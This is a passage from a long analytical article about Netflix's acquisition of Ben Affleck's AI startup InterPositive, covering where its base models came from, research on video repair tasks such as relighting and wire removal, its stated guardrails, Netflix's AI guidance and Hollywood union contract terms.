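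The lack of variety is probably a bigger problem than the lack of hours. Those 150 hours might contain a dozen sets and a few dozen faces, with the same lines repeated many times. A network starting from random weights would have to learn what a door or a hand is from that footage alone. It could learn to reproduce the dailies, but it would have no basis for inferring what the unseen side of a chair looks like.

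Pulliam-Moore doubts that even InterPositive's core models were trained on enough production scenarios to handle any scene filmmakers think of. He writes that the company's pitch depends on such broad training, and that no standard of good lighting suits every film. He suggests this may be why the models need dailies before they are useful. He is probably right about lighting, since the dailies show how that film uses it. Dailies help much less with the range of scenarios. If the director wants rain on the kitchen window and the crew filmed only in sunshine, the model's ability to generate rain must come from earlier training.

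### Where the base model came from

In Netflix's announcement, Affleck wrote of "a proprietary dataset" and "our first model" and didn't mention anyone else's model. This suggested that InterPositive had trained a model from scratch on its own footage. TheWrap reported that the startup "built its own model using footage it shot itself".

Affleck gave a different account seven months later, on GQ's podcast *One More Question*. Europa Press' *Ben Affleck se revela como un entusiasta y experto en inteligencia artificial* (2026) quotes his answer in Spanish. Translated back into English, his answer was that he filmed for about eight months with a lot of cameras and equipment, and created a dataset for last-stage training so that open models could carry out discrete tasks. His original wording will differ a little, but the Spanish ("entrenamiento de última etapa para que los modelos abiertos")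 leaves little doubt about the meaning.

Open models are ones whose weights anyone can download, and "last-stage" training is training done after the base training. So InterPositive fine-tuned models that other developers had built. The remark also confirms the eight-month figure for the filming, whose only source until then was an unidentified clip.

Press reports of Affleck's separate interview with Bloomberg's Lucas Shaw, at the Screentime conference on 30 September, do not include the remark about open models. He did discuss other companies' training data there. The News International's *Ben Affleck drops his bold vision for AI's role in filmmaking* (2026) quotes him as worried that "most of the models being used" had been trained on the work of his peers, people he knows. He said he was uncomfortable with that and thought it was "not really a viable business".

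He went further in an interview with The Hollywood Reporter that same week. As quoted in *Ben Affleck explains his 'simple' approach to AI*, he said he wouldn't use anything that "trains on or has learned from any work that is copywritten". He added that the company had created a proprietary dataset so that it "wouldn't have to be extractive".

The March announcement and the podcast answer are compatible. Developers routinely call a fine-tuned model their own, and the announcement never states that the soundstage dataset was the only footage used to train the model. But it leaves out that most of the learning had taken place elsewhere, which is a large omission in a statement about how the company built its technology.

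InterPositive's claims about clean data are harder to reconcile with its use of open base models. TheWrap reports the company as saying that it used no public assets or copy-protected material when it trained its model. That could be true of InterPositive's own training whatever data the base model was trained on. Affleck's comment to The Hollywood Reporter is broader, because "has learned from" would also cover the base training. It can't be literally right, since licensed footage and the footage Affleck shot on his own soundstage are also under copyright. He presumably meant work used without permission, in which case the statement is true only if the developers of the open models had permission for everything they used.

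Such a base model is possible. Lightricks, an Israeli software company, says it trains its open LTX video models on footage licensed from Getty Images and Shutterstock. Asteria, the AI studio that Pulliam-Moore compares with InterPositive, also says it licensed the material for its core model. But many developers of open video models disclose very little about where their footage came from. Affleck himself said that most models in use had been trained on his peers' work.

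The published accounts don't name the open models InterPositive used. Joe Penna, the company's chief creative technologist, previously worked at Stability AI, according to TheWrap. That suggests the team knew open models well, but it is very weak evidence about which ones they chose.

Fine-tuning a base model trained on unlicensed films doesn't remove their influence. In the one-block example, 97.5 per cent of the weights would be unchanged, and even training all of them would start from the values the original developer set. If the base model learned from thousands of films used without permission how a face turns towards a window, a production model built on it would benefit from those films too. It's unclear whether courts would consider that unlawful, but Affleck said he wouldn't use such a model.

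The claim of clean training data is plausible for the soundstage dataset, which the company filmed itself, but unproven for the underlying models. Netflix could do a lot to settle this by naming the base model, because outsiders could then check what its developer has said about the training footage.

### Who keeps the footage and the model

Hollywood's AI dispute is partly about "who owns the data", as The Ankler puts it. According to Michigan Public, Affleck said in the March video that filmmakers build their own proprietary models. TheWrap says that supplying the dailies gives filmmakers control over how powerful and specialised a model becomes. Neither report gives contract terms, such as who stores the model or when it must be deleted.

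"Filmmakers" is also imprecise here, because the studio or production company normally owns the dailies, not the director. That company would be the natural owner of a model trained on them. On a film that Netflix produces and owns, the owner would usually be Netflix. Pulliam-Moore's description, in which Netflix creates the project-specific versions, fits this reading better than the idea that a director would own a private model.

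Owning the production model might not be worth much without the base model. In the example above, the film's own part is a 0.7 GB file that is unusable without the other 39 blocks. A production company that took its file elsewhere would need exactly the same base model. If that is an open model, the company could download it, subject to the licence, unless InterPositive's soundstage training had changed the weights first. In that case, it would need Netflix's version.

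*Hollywood Embraces Video Generation*, an article from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, describes a comparable deal in which the startup Runway fine-tunes its own video models for the studio Lionsgate. Because they are separate companies, each has a reason to write down what the other may keep. On its own films, Netflix can hold the dailies, the production model and the base model, and the rules for moving anything between them are internal policy.

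The most important of those rules would cover whether one film's dailies can improve the tools for the next. Bloomberg Law reported in March that the technology "learns as it goes". This could just mean that a production's model improves as more of its own dailies arrive, or it could mean that corrections made on one film go into a shared model. The company's pending synthetic-data application, which includes annotated dailies and feedback from working productions, would cover something like the shared model. Netflix hasn't said publicly which it is, though a director whose cinematographer spent months developing a look for one film would have good reason to ask.

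## The repairs: continuity, lighting, missing shots, framing, wires and backgrounds

In the video Netflix released with the deal, Affleck said filmmakers can use their own production model to remove wires from stunts, reframe a shot, get a shot they missed, shape the lighting and enhance the backgrounds, according to Michigan Public. Follows also lists correcting continuity errors. Moltenbrey reports in *A trusted companion or a wolf in sheep's clothing?* that Affleck designed the tool for specific problems he runs into as a filmmaker.

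Neither InterPositive nor Netflix has published test results for any of the six repairs. Netflix names missing shots, background replacements and incorrect lighting as problems the first model learned to handle, but doesn't say how well it handles them. No Film School's *Ben Affleck’s AI Startup Reportedly Cost Netflix $600 Million* said in March that its writers hadn't seen the tool in action. Affleck has since confirmed using AI in his film *Animals* but declined to say what for, according to AV Club's *Ben Affleck praises his "ethical" AI use in new film Animals* (2026).

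The best available evidence is therefore research on comparable methods. Netflix researchers worked on several of the studies below, but they tested their own methods, not InterPositive's tools. The scores show what this kind of technology can do, and InterPositive's tools could perform better or worse.

The repairs differ a lot in how much of the original footage survives.

| Repair | What can stay as filmed | What the tool has to supply |
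|---|---|---|
| Removing a wire | Nearly everything | A thin strip of background |
| Replacing a background | The actors and whatever is in front of them | Everything behind them |
| Reframing | The whole picture, if the tool only crops it | Sharpness, or whatever the new frame uncovers |
| Fixing continuity | Everything away from the faulty object | The object as it should be, with its shadow |
| Relighting | Shapes and movement | New brightness and colour for almost every pixel |
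| Supplying a missing shot | Possibly nothing | Possibly the whole picture |

### Removing a wire

When a stunt performer jumps off a roof on a steel wire, the wire has to be there, but the audience mustn't see it. An effects artist normally covers it with background from another frame. The best source is a clean plate, a shot of the same view without the performer. Without one, the artist can often copy the hidden strip of wall from an earlier or later frame, because the wire covers different parts of the wall as it moves.

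Removing a wire means replacing only a small part of the picture. A wire 4 mm thick, 5 metres from a 35 mm lens, makes an image 35 × 4 ÷ 5,000 = 0.028 mm wide on the sensor. If the sensor is 25 mm wide and records 4,096 pixels across, the wire is about 5 pixels wide. Even if it runs from the top of the frame to the bottom, it covers only about 0.1 per cent of the picture.

To remove a wire, a model has to infer what is behind it. For a brick wall, the neighbouring pixels and frames provide nearly enough information. Hair, smoke and a flapping sleeve are harder, since no other frame shows them in exactly the same position. The tool may also have to remove the wire's shadow and smooth out the costume where the harness pulls at it.

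*VOID* (Motamed, Harvey and colleagues, 2026), a study from Netflix and the INSAIT institute at Sofia University, describes a more ambitious kind of removal. Existing tools could fill in the background behind a deleted object and clean up its shadows and reflections. VOID is also meant to change whatever the object caused. For example, if someone deletes the middle dominoes from a video of a falling row, the last ones should stay standing.

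The user clicks on the object to remove, and a vision-language model works out what else in the scene would change. The system combines the selection and the predicted changes in a mask that marks each area as the object, something it affects, both, or something to leave alone. A video model then generates the scene without the object. If the removal changes how other objects move, a second pass can keep them from bending or stretching. The researchers trained the system on about 6,400 pairs of computer-generated clips, each showing a scene with and without the object.

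The researchers tested VOID on 75 real videos. Each of 25 participants viewed five videos and picked the best result from seven tools for each one. VOID won 81 of the 125 choices, or 65 per cent. Runway's commercial editing tool, which worked from written instructions instead of a mask, came second with 18 per cent. Three AI models also scored the results. All three gave VOID its lowest marks for physical interactions, between 2.6 and 3.7 out of 5, but every rival scored lower on that measure. VOID did worse when the camera was very close to the object or at an unusual angle, and its clips lasted only a few seconds.

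VOID would be awkward to use for removing a stunt wire, because the physically correct result is that the performer falls. Many of its training clips show objects dropping once their support is gone. The performer has to stay in the air in the finished shot, so an artist would have to mark him as something to leave alone. A simpler tool that only fills in the background suits most wires better.

### Replacing a background

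A crane may be visible through the kitchen window, or the crew may have built the kitchen on a stage with nothing outside. Artists have long dealt with this by cutting out the actors and layering them over a new view. The outline is the difficult part, because a pixel at the edge of someone's hair usually contains some hair and some background:

pixel = coverage × hair + (1 − coverage) × background

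Suppose a strand of the sister's dark hair covers 40 per cent of a pixel. The hair has a brightness of 20 and the sunny window behind it has a brightness of 200, so the camera records 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 200 = 128. If the director wants dusk outside, with a brightness of 50, the pixel should become 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 38. If it stays at 128, the sister's hair will have a bright halo.

The tool has only the pixel's value, 128. From that it must estimate how much of the pixel is hair, how dark the hair is and how bright the background was, and many combinations of the three give 128. A green screen helps because the background colour is known in advance. Motion blur and glass cause the same problem.

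The new view also has to shift correctly as the camera moves, and the light on the actors has to suit it. If the crew filmed the sister with sun on her face, she will look wrong in front of a dusk window, even if her outline is clean. A big change of background therefore usually needs relighting too.

Mohsen Mousavi, a vice-president at Eyeline, Netflix's effects and research arm, has shown demonstrations that combine the two. Фильм Про's *«Не просто жмём кнопки»*, a Russian trade report on his talk in Turin, says Eyeline moved a scene shot without green screens to a different location. But the studio had recorded that scene with a volumetric system, which captures actors in three dimensions. Ordinary dailies contain much less information about the actors' shape.

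### Changing the frame

"Reframing" can mean three different operations, the simplest of which is cropping. If a crew films at 8,192 pixels across for a film that will finish at 4,096, the editor can crop to half the width and still have full resolution. If the crew filmed at 4,096, the same crop keeps only a quarter of the pixels needed. AI enlargement can supply the rest, but the skin texture or fabric weave it adds is a guess.

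The second operation is widening the frame, for example when the camera operator has cut off the top of the brother's head. The crew would normally need another take. A model has to extend the picture past its edges, which it can do fairly safely if another shot shows that part of the room.

Moving the camera is much harder because it changes the perspective. In the earlier parallax example, the brother's image moves 7 mm further across the sensor than the wall's, or 28 per cent of the frame's width. A strip of wall that wide comes into view from behind him, and the original frame doesn't show it.

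Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Vista4D*, a study from Eyeline and Netflix, tested a way of doing this:

1. Software estimates how far away everything in the clip is and turns the pixels into a cloud of coloured points in three dimensions.
2. It separates moving things from still ones. Points on still things stay in the cloud for the whole clip, so a patch of wall visible in frame 10 can fill a gap in frame 40.
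3. The user chooses a new camera path, and the software draws the cloud from there. The result has holes and distorted shapes.
4. A video model uses this rough picture and the original clip to generate the finished shot. It is a fine-tuned version of Wan 2.1, the open model used as an example in the previous section.

The researchers tested Vista4D on 110 combinations of clip and camera path. For 30 of these, 42 people compared its results with those of five other methods. They preferred Vista4D 67 per cent of the time for preserving the original content, 68 per cent for following the camera path and 77 per cent for overall quality.

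A separate test compared the generated views with real ones, using phone videos that several cameras had recorded at the same time. The measure was PSNR, which depends on the typical error in a pixel:

PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(full brightness range ÷ typical error)

Vista4D scored 14.1 decibels, the best of the six methods, but this corresponds to a typical error of about 20 per cent of the full range. PSNR is a harsh measure here, because a picture that looks perfect can score badly if everything in it is a few pixels out of place. Even so, the two tests together suggest that a new angle can convince viewers without closely matching what a second camera would have recorded.

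Four months later, Mao, Dai and colleagues (2026) showed an example in *Manifold4D* in which Vista4D didn't align the subject with the geometry of the requested view. They were promoting a competing method, so they had a reason to pick a bad case. But Lin and colleagues had already acknowledged a related limitation, which is that users can't control how closely Vista4D follows the point cloud and how freely the video model corrects it. A director who has planned a precise composition would want that control.

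Filmmakers who already use AI have asked for more control too. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Film Creation*, had 100 artists rate video generators on a seven-point scale. The artists rated camera control 6.35 for importance and 4.71 for current performance, and editing part of a picture 6.24 and 4.33. The importance scores probably still hold, although the performance scores are well out of date.

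### Fixing a continuity error

No Film School's *Ben Affleck’s $600M Bet on AI* gives the example of a coffee cup that moved between takes. An editor would first look for a take where the cup is in the right place, or crop it out. If neither works, an effects artist can paint the cup out and add one from another take.

A model has to do the same two jobs, working out what the table looks like under the old cup and then putting a matching cup in the new place, at the right size and with the right shadow. If the brother's hand passes in front of the cup, it has to hide the cup properly in every frame. Someone also has to decide which shot is correct. Software could detect that the cup is full in one shot and half empty in the next, but the right level depends on how the scene is meant to play.

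Changing the level of the coffee may be harder than moving the cup if the actor drinks from it. If a straight-sided cup 8 cm wide and 10 cm deep is half full, he can tip it about 51 degrees before the coffee reaches the rim, but only about 14 degrees if it is filled to 1 cm below the rim. If he tipped a half-full cup 40 degrees during filming and the tool raises the coffee to the higher level, the coffee should spill. The tool would have to hide the coffee or change the movement of his wrist, which is part of the performance, so many editors would leave the error in.

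According to Фильм Про, Mousavi said generative models still handle water unpredictably, and Eyeline is working on ways for artists to control it.

The published tests also don't cover the main difficulty of continuity, which is matching one shot to the next. VOID's participants judged each clip by itself, so the results don't show whether a repaired cup would look the same in the following shot.

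### Relighting a conversation filmed at noon and at five o'clock

Newsshooter's *Netflix buys Ben Affleck’s InterPositive AI startup* (2026) lists grading and relighting as separate functions of InterPositive's model. An outdoor version of the conversation shows why they differ.

Suppose the crew films the sister's close-up on the back step at noon and the brother's at five, but on screen they are talking at the same moment. At noon the sun is high, so her brow casts a shadow over her eyes. By five the sun is low and shines straight into his.

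For a matt surface such as dry skin, a simple formula gives the brightness:

brightness = reflectance × (sun × angle × visibility + sky)

Reflectance is the share of light the skin reflects, here 0.4. The angle term is 1 when the skin faces the sun directly and falls to 0 when the skin is edge-on to the sun. Visibility is 1 in sunlight and 0 in shadow. Suppose that, in arbitrary units, the sun is 10 and the sky 2 at noon, and the sun is 3 and the sky 0.8 at five on a hazy afternoon. The angle term is 0.5 at noon and 0.9 at five.

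- Forehead at noon: 0.4 × (10 × 0.5 × 1 + 2) = 2.8
- Eye socket at noon: 0.4 × (10 × 0.5 × 0 + 2) = 0.8
- Forehead and eye socket at five: 0.4 × (3 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.8) = 1.4

The colourist can double the brightness of the five o'clock shot and take out the orange of the evening light.

| | Five o'clock, as filmed | After doubling | Needed to match noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 1.4 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
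| Eye socket | 1.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 |

The forehead now matches, but the eye socket is 3.5 times too bright. No grade that treats the whole frame the same way can fix this, because both areas started with the same value and must end with the same value. The colourist can draw a shape around the eyes, make it track the head and darken only that area. This works for a soft shadow on a fairly still face. If the scene calls for noon sun through a tree, the colourist would have to draw the shadow of every leaf.

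Crews try to avoid the problem by filming both close-ups at the same time of day, or by blocking the sun with a large cloth and using lamps. Otherwise they may have to reshoot one of the close-ups.

The grading program DaVinci Resolve already includes a relighting tool, according to CineD's *Advanced AI-Based Facial Relighting with DifFRelight by Netflix Eyeline Studios*. Eyeline's own DifFRelight gives much finer control, including over reflections in the eyes, but it starts from faces captured in flat, even light, and the brother's close-up was shot in sunlight.

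To relight that close-up, a tool has to estimate how far his brow sticks out, which dark patches are shadow and which are eyebrow, and where the existing light comes from. *LightCrafter* (Guo, Litman and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into stages. Existing models first estimate the scene's shape and surface properties, such as colour and shininess, with the original lighting removed. An ordinary graphics program then lights this reconstruction from the new direction, which puts the shadows roughly where they belong but with jagged edges and holes. Finally, a video model turns this rough version into a realistic shot. The sun has one fixed position in the reconstruction, which helps keep the shadows steady from frame to frame.

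On 200 computer-generated clips, LightCrafter scored a PSNR of 24.2 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of roughly 6 per cent of the brightness range. The best rival's error was about 9 per cent. On photographs of ten real scenes under different lights, LightCrafter's error was about 10 per cent and the best rival's was about 14 per cent. The clips showed objects on a flat surface and the photographs showed interiors, so these scores are weak evidence of how well LightCrafter would perform on faces.

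The researchers also asked 16 people to choose the best of five methods for 11 videos. LightCrafter won 68 per cent of the choices for accurate lighting, but only 46 per cent for preserving the content of the scene. Both results are well above the 20 per cent expected by chance. But a director would probably care most about preserving the content, since a relit close-up is no use if the actor's expression has changed.

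LightCrafter had trouble with motion blur, thin structures, shiny or transparent surfaces, and shots with little parallax. The last is a problem for film dialogue because a camera on a tripod produces almost no parallax. When the shape estimate was poor enough, the video model sometimes generated plausible but incorrect details.

Other work deals with people directly. *Pixel Cube* (2026) relights videos of faces, and its demonstrations include matching the lighting between clips, which is the back-step problem. It reports that a version trained on synthetic data did worse on real footage. *Lux Post Facto* (2025) similarly found that training only on simulated lighting gave smooth but blurry video, while a model that processed each frame separately made the shadows on the cheek and shoulder flicker. *Video Generation Models Are Inherent Lighting Estimators* (2026) also found obvious instability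 when it applied image relighting methods one frame at a time.

Processing many frames together reduces the flicker, but a model can only take so many at once. Longer shots have to go through in chunks, and the light may jump where two chunks meet. *HorizonRelight* (2026) measures this jump by taking 57 frames and adding the same frames in reverse as a second chunk. The frames on either side of the join are then identical, so any difference between their relit versions must come from the model. The paper's own method reduced the difference but didn't remove it.

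In October 2025, *Yesnt* concluded that diffusion models alone weren't ready for relighting footage from a capture stage, mainly because they handled longer sequences poorly. LightCrafter has since done well on clips of 200 frames, or about eight seconds, so that conclusion is probably too harsh now. But its developers still saw the look of very long shots drift slowly.

### Supplying a missing shot

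In another of No Film School's examples, the sun goes down before the crew can get the last shot. A production would normally film it on a pick-up day, when a small crew shoots whatever the edit still needs. A close-up of some keys might take only an hour and a stand-in's hand, but a shot of the lead actor can mean bringing him back from another job and rebuilding the set.

How much a model must invent depends on what the other cameras recorded. If a wide shot shows the brother's face, a tool like Vista4D can try to move the viewpoint closer, and his timing and expression still come from the take. If the only shot of that moment is over his shoulder, the production model may have learned what his face looks like, but no camera recorded his expression. A close-up made from that shot would contain a performance he never gave, so it matters a great deal who has to approve it.

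In one demonstration, Lin and colleagues added pictures of the location from other angles to the point cloud, and the model invented less of the background. They suggest using alternate camera angles from a film set in the same way. A production planning to use such tools could cheaply film the empty kitchen from every side before taking it down.

This repair would be fairly easy to test. InterPositive could take a scene that several cameras filmed at once, hide the footage from one of them, have the tool generate that angle and compare the result with the real footage. If the company used more than one camera at a time for the soundstage dataset, it may already have the footage it needs. The comparison would show how often the tool gets an actor's expression or the shape of a key wrong, which matters more than whether viewers find the shot convincing.

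### What a cinema needs

Research clips have much lower resolution than cinema films. Digital Cinema Initiatives, a standards venture of the Hollywood studios, specifies two picture sizes, the larger of which is 4,096 by 2,160 pixels. That is 34 times as many pixels as the 672 by 384 frames used in Vista4D's tests, and 26 times as many as LightCrafter's 720 by 480 frames. At Vista4D's test size, the 4 mm stunt wire would be less than one pixel wide.

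Software can enlarge the results, but it has to invent more detail to do so. For a small repair such as removing a wire, an artist can avoid this by cutting out the area around the wire, running the model on that piece at full size and laying it back over the original. Relighting and missing shots need the whole frame, so low resolution affects them most.

Cinema pictures also have finer gradations of colour than ordinary online video. The studios' standard uses 12 bits for each of three colour channels, or 4,096 levels, while ordinary online video has 8 bits, or 256 levels. If a model produces a dusk sky with only a few dozen levels and the colourist brightens it, visible bands can appear. *Video Generation Models Are Inherent Lighting Estimators* found that standard video models lack the precision for high dynamic range, meaning pictures that hold detail in both very bright and very dark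 areas. It reports good results from replacing the part of the model that compresses and expands the picture and then fine-tuning the rest. The problem can therefore be solved, but an open model has to be modified first.

Vista4D and LightCrafter are also limited to 49 frames at a time, about two seconds of film. LightCrafter joins longer shots from chunks that overlap by 12 frames, so a four-second shot takes three chunks and an unbroken minute takes 39. Each chunk took about 15 minutes on one graphics card. If processing time grew only in proportion to the number of pixels, two seconds at cinema size would take about six and a half hours. A studio can spread the work over many machines, so processing time is a less serious problem than the flicker and drift.

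Mousavi's description of the work at Eyeline is the closest available to an insider's account, since Netflix was moving InterPositive's team there. According to Фильм Про, he said generative models can do 60 to 70 per cent of the job. The rest, which he considers the part that matters in film, is keeping frames stable, reaching the required resolution and giving artists full control. His percentages are rough, and he wasn't describing InterPositive's tools in particular. But unstable frames and insufficient resolution are the problems that show up most clearly in the published research, and his studio still relies on effects artists to fix them.

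## What the guardrails are and what each can prevent

Affleck mentions the guardrails in only one sentence of Netflix's announcement of the deal. He writes, "We also built in restraints to protect creative intent," so that creative decisions stay "in the hands of artists". He doesn't say what the restraints are, who can switch them off, or which artist decides when two artists disagree.

Ben Affleck had made a similar promise in a 2024 patent application. According to The A.V. Club's *We all know what AI mogul Ben Affleck means*, the application aims to improve the creative process without "supplanting the creative vision" of human filmmakers. The application also discusses recruiting "ambassadors" to get directors used to AI. Both passages state a goal without explaining how the software would meet it.

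The promise of "built in" guardrails could refer to any of five things, which differ in who would enforce them. That wording does suggest a feature of the tools rather than a company policy.

| Possible guardrail | Who would enforce it | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on training data | InterPositive, when it chooses the footage | Only by inspecting the dataset |
| Limits on function | Whoever controls the software's settings | Partly, by using the tool |
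| Controls in cinematographers' language | Nobody, since the model either follows an instruction or doesn't | Yes, with access to the tool |
| A separate model for each production | Netflix, which runs the system | Hardly, without Netflix's records |
| Rules on who approves a change | Netflix, and the unions where a contract applies | Partly, by reading the contracts |

### Limits on training data and on function

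The evidence for a limit on training data is Affleck's own statement that the datasets and models focus on techniques "rather than performances". If the soundstage dataset contains no famous actors, the models can't learn a star's mannerisms from it. They could still have learned those mannerisms from the open base model they are built on, and they learn the cast's faces as soon as a production supplies its dailies.

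Such a limit affects whose work the model learned from and has little to do with creative intent. A model trained entirely on footage the company filmed itself could still relight the kitchen scene in a way the director hates.

The evidence for a limit on what the tools can do is better, though it also comes from the company. According to TheWrap, Netflix stressed that the technology doesn't generate whole scenes or actors from a simple written prompt. A developer could enforce that by leaving out the text-only option, so that every job has to start from filmed footage. The software could also cap how much noise it adds to a shot, which would keep the result close to what the camera recorded, or compare the faces in the result with those in the dailies and reject any that don't match. InterPositive hasn't said whether it does any of these.

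The first two guardrails are settings, which an engineer could change without retraining the model. A filmmaker using the tool could see that it has no box for a text-only prompt, but couldn't tell whether the underlying model would accept one.

A limit on generating whole scenes is also hard to define when the tool can supply missing shots. If the editor cuts the two-minute kitchen scene every four seconds, it has 30 shots. Nobody would call one generated close-up of the keys a generated scene, but a production could request shots one at a time until it had replaced all 30, without asking for a scene. To prevent this, the company would need a rule about the total, such as a maximum share of generated frames, and it hasn't announced one.

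### Controls, separate models and approval

The captioner patent that Follows analysed is good evidence that Affleck's team wanted controls that use cinematographers' language. Such controls would make the model less likely to produce something other than what the filmmaker asked for, which is one threat to creative intent.

An outsider with access could easily test these controls. Changing from a 35 mm to a 50 mm lens without moving the camera should enlarge everything by a factor of 50 ÷ 35, or about 1.43. If the brother's face is 400 pixels wide in the first version, it should be about 571 pixels wide in the second, and the wall behind him should grow by the same proportion. If his face grows more than the wall, the model has moved the camera instead.

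Precise controls make the tool follow instructions more closely, but they work equally well for anyone who has them and don't settle whose instructions the tool should follow. A studio executive who wants a brighter kitchen can ask for a stronger lamp in exactly the words the cinematographer would use.

Keeping each production's model separate would stop one film's look from turning up in the next. Netflix hasn't said whether it keeps the models separate.

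Netflix could test for leaks between films by hanging a picture with an unusual pattern in one film's kitchen set, training that film's model on the dailies, and later asking another film's model for a picture on a kitchen wall. If the pattern appeared, something would have leaked, but its absence would be weaker evidence that nothing had, because a model can retain things that a particular request doesn't bring out. Keeping the films' models separate also doesn't address disputes within one film, where everyone works with the same model.

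Of the five guardrails, only an approval rule would directly address who makes the decisions. The software could record who requested each change, which footage it used and who accepted the result. It could also block the export of a finished shot until the director had signed off. None of this requires new AI, since production companies already use software to track versions of effects shots. Such a rule would fit Affleck's phrase "the hands of artists", but neither he nor Netflix has described one.

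"Restraints" therefore most likely means a combination of limits on what the tools can do and precise controls. Both have some support beyond the sentence that uses the word. A developer can build both into a tool, but neither prevents a studio from overruling a director.

### Patents on styles, generated films and a phone app

The company's patent filings cover much more than repairing footage. One granted patent, US 12,511,837, covers AI video creation "with predetermined styles". Beverly Boy also lists an international application on generating video that meets professional film standards and another on AI filmmaking tools for consumers. It says the consumer tools would be phone apps that turn home videos into cinematic productions, using packages such as "Classic 70's mob movie".

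The application on generating professional-standard video is the hardest to reconcile with the stated limit on function, although its title doesn't show whether the method starts from filmed footage. The consumer app fits that limit better, because it starts from a video someone has already shot. It fits less well with protecting a cinematographer's choices, because a package sets the colours, contrast and lighting together, whereas the vocabulary in the captioner patent lets someone choose them one at a time. If a studio applied the same package to every episode of a series, each cinematographer would have less to decide.

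However, patent filings often cover more than a company's products. Affleck's team also filed these applications before the sale, when it might have needed several kinds of customers. Netflix has since said it has no plans to sell the technology commercially, so a consumer app is unlikely for now.

The filings suggest that the stated limits are a product decision, since the inventors saw uses for the technology outside them. Netflix could decide to pursue those uses later. The A.V. Club reports that Netflix had already begun using the technology to generate scenes for some productions, but doesn't say how much of those scenes was filmed with a camera.

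### Netflix's guidance to its partners

Netflix had published rules on generative AI before it bought InterPositive. TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production* notes that they also apply to "partner vendors", which could include outside effects companies. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the principles that a production has to check before using a tool:

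- The output doesn't copy identifiable features of material the production doesn't own.
- The tool doesn't store, reuse or train on production data.
- Where possible, the work takes place in a secure company environment.
- The generated material is temporary and won't be in the finished film.
- The tool doesn't replace or generate performances, or work covered by union contracts, without consent.

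If the answer to any of these is "no" or "unsure", the production must take the question to its Netflix contact and may need written approval.

InterPositive's tools fail two of these tests by design, because they train on dailies, which are production data, and make shots for the finished film. Generating a missing close-up of an actor may fail the last test as well. Read literally, the guidance would require a decision from Netflix for most uses of InterPositive.

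Netflix probably wrote the training rule with outside tools in mind. ETCentric's *Netflix Publishes Partner Guidelines for GenAI Production Use* describes the principles as largely about avoiding legal risk and protecting the company's intellectual property. If a director uploads dailies to an outside service, that service might use them to improve its product for all its customers. Training a model inside Netflix doesn't create the same risk for the company, but it can still create one for the cinematographer, whose look might help Netflix make its next film.

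According to Cineuropa, the guidance requires documented consent for significant alterations to an actor's performance, and Netflix warns that even subtle changes to delivery, tone or intent may raise legal and reputational concerns. That warning could cover a relit close-up in which the actor's expression has shifted slightly.

But under these rules Netflix, not the director, gives final approval. In Knobbe Martens' *Mark Lezama Discusses Netflix's AI Content Policy with World Trademark Review*, Lezama, a copyright lawyer, says the guidance can reduce Netflix's legal and reputational risk, but that its effectiveness depends on whether partners comply. Outsiders can read the rules but can't see the requests or approvals, and Netflix can change the rules at any time.

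The guidance matters most outside the United States. StreamTV Insider's *Netflix publishes partner guidelines for GenAI use in content production* points out that Netflix operates in 190 countries, many of them not covered by Hollywood's union contracts. Local law and unions may still apply, but a director there can't rely on those contracts.

### What the union contracts add

Union contracts are harder for a studio to ignore because a union can take a breach to arbitration. All four main Hollywood contracts had AI terms in force in December 2026.

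| Union | Contract period | AI terms closest to InterPositive's tools |
|---|---|---|
| Writers (WGA) | May 2026 to May 2030 | Notice if a company licenses their work to train commercial AI |
| Actors (SAG-AFTRA) | July 2026 to June 2030 | Consent for many uses of digital replicas, and bargaining over synthetic performers |
| Directors (DGA) | Four years from July 2026 | Consultation on creative uses of AI, and the right to direct generated footage |
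| Crew (IATSE) | August 2024 to July 2027 | No duty to write prompts that displace another covered worker |

The writers' terms have the least to do with repairing footage. WGA (2026) reports that the new contract keeps all the protections from 2023 and adds the notice about training. Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026) reports that the studios must also meet regularly with the union about their use of AI. These terms don't give writers a right to approve a generated shot, even if it changes the meaning of a scene.

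IATSE represents most film crews, including many cinematographers and editors. Its AI terms mainly protect jobs. They don't, for example, give a cinematographer a veto over the lighting of the finished film.

The notice rules about training hardly apply to InterPositive. Producers must give notice when they license actors' performances for payment to an unaffiliated company to train a public, commercially available generative system, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Netflix owns InterPositive and uses the technology on its own productions, so if it trains a model on footage it also owns, there is no outside company, licence fee or public product. The directors' rule likewise depends on an employer licensing a director's work, according to the Miami Herald. Where these rules do apply, the actors' and writers'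 unions get notice and a discussion but no right to refuse.

The actors' contract is stronger on digital replicas, meaning computer-made copies of a performer's face, body or voice. Producers must restrict access to replicas to people with a legitimate business need and make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised use or copying. If the kitchen film's model can generate the brother's face on request, the union could argue that the model contains his replica, and try to use the contract to enforce some separation between productions. Netflix could reply that a model able to produce rooms, cups and many other faces isn't a replica of anyone, and an arbitrator would have to decide.

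### Making a close-up from someone else's camera angle

Suppose the brother sees the house keys on the table, but the crew filmed that moment only from behind him. In the edit, the director decides the scene needs his face. The production model has learned that face from other shots, so it can generate the close-up.

None of the company's stated limits would stop this. Missing shots are one of the problems the tools are meant to solve, and the model would be showing an actor who is already in the film. TheWrap reports that in the video Netflix released with the deal, Affleck said the tool isn't a way of imposing "something alien or foreign to the character". But an expression can fit the character and still be one the actor would never have chosen at that moment.

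The actor's contract offers more protection. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024) explains that the employer owns the material from an actor's work on a film, but can't use a replica of the actor without consent and, in most cases, further payment. The new contract makes clear that these requirements also cover replicas made from the film's own footage. Previously, a studio might have argued that the rules didn't cover a replica made without scanning the actor. The union's members have approved the new contract, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*.

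An exception lets a producer make a digital alteration without additional consent if it stays within what was originally "scripted, performed and/or recorded". The Association of Talent Agents notes that "scripted" now refers only to a script the actor had received by the last day he performed the scene.

That change settles some cases. If the script had the brother smile at the keys, and he smiled while the camera was behind him, the producer has a strong argument that a generated smile needs no further consent. If someone rewrote the scene after the shoot so that he bursts into tears, the producer can't rely on the new script.

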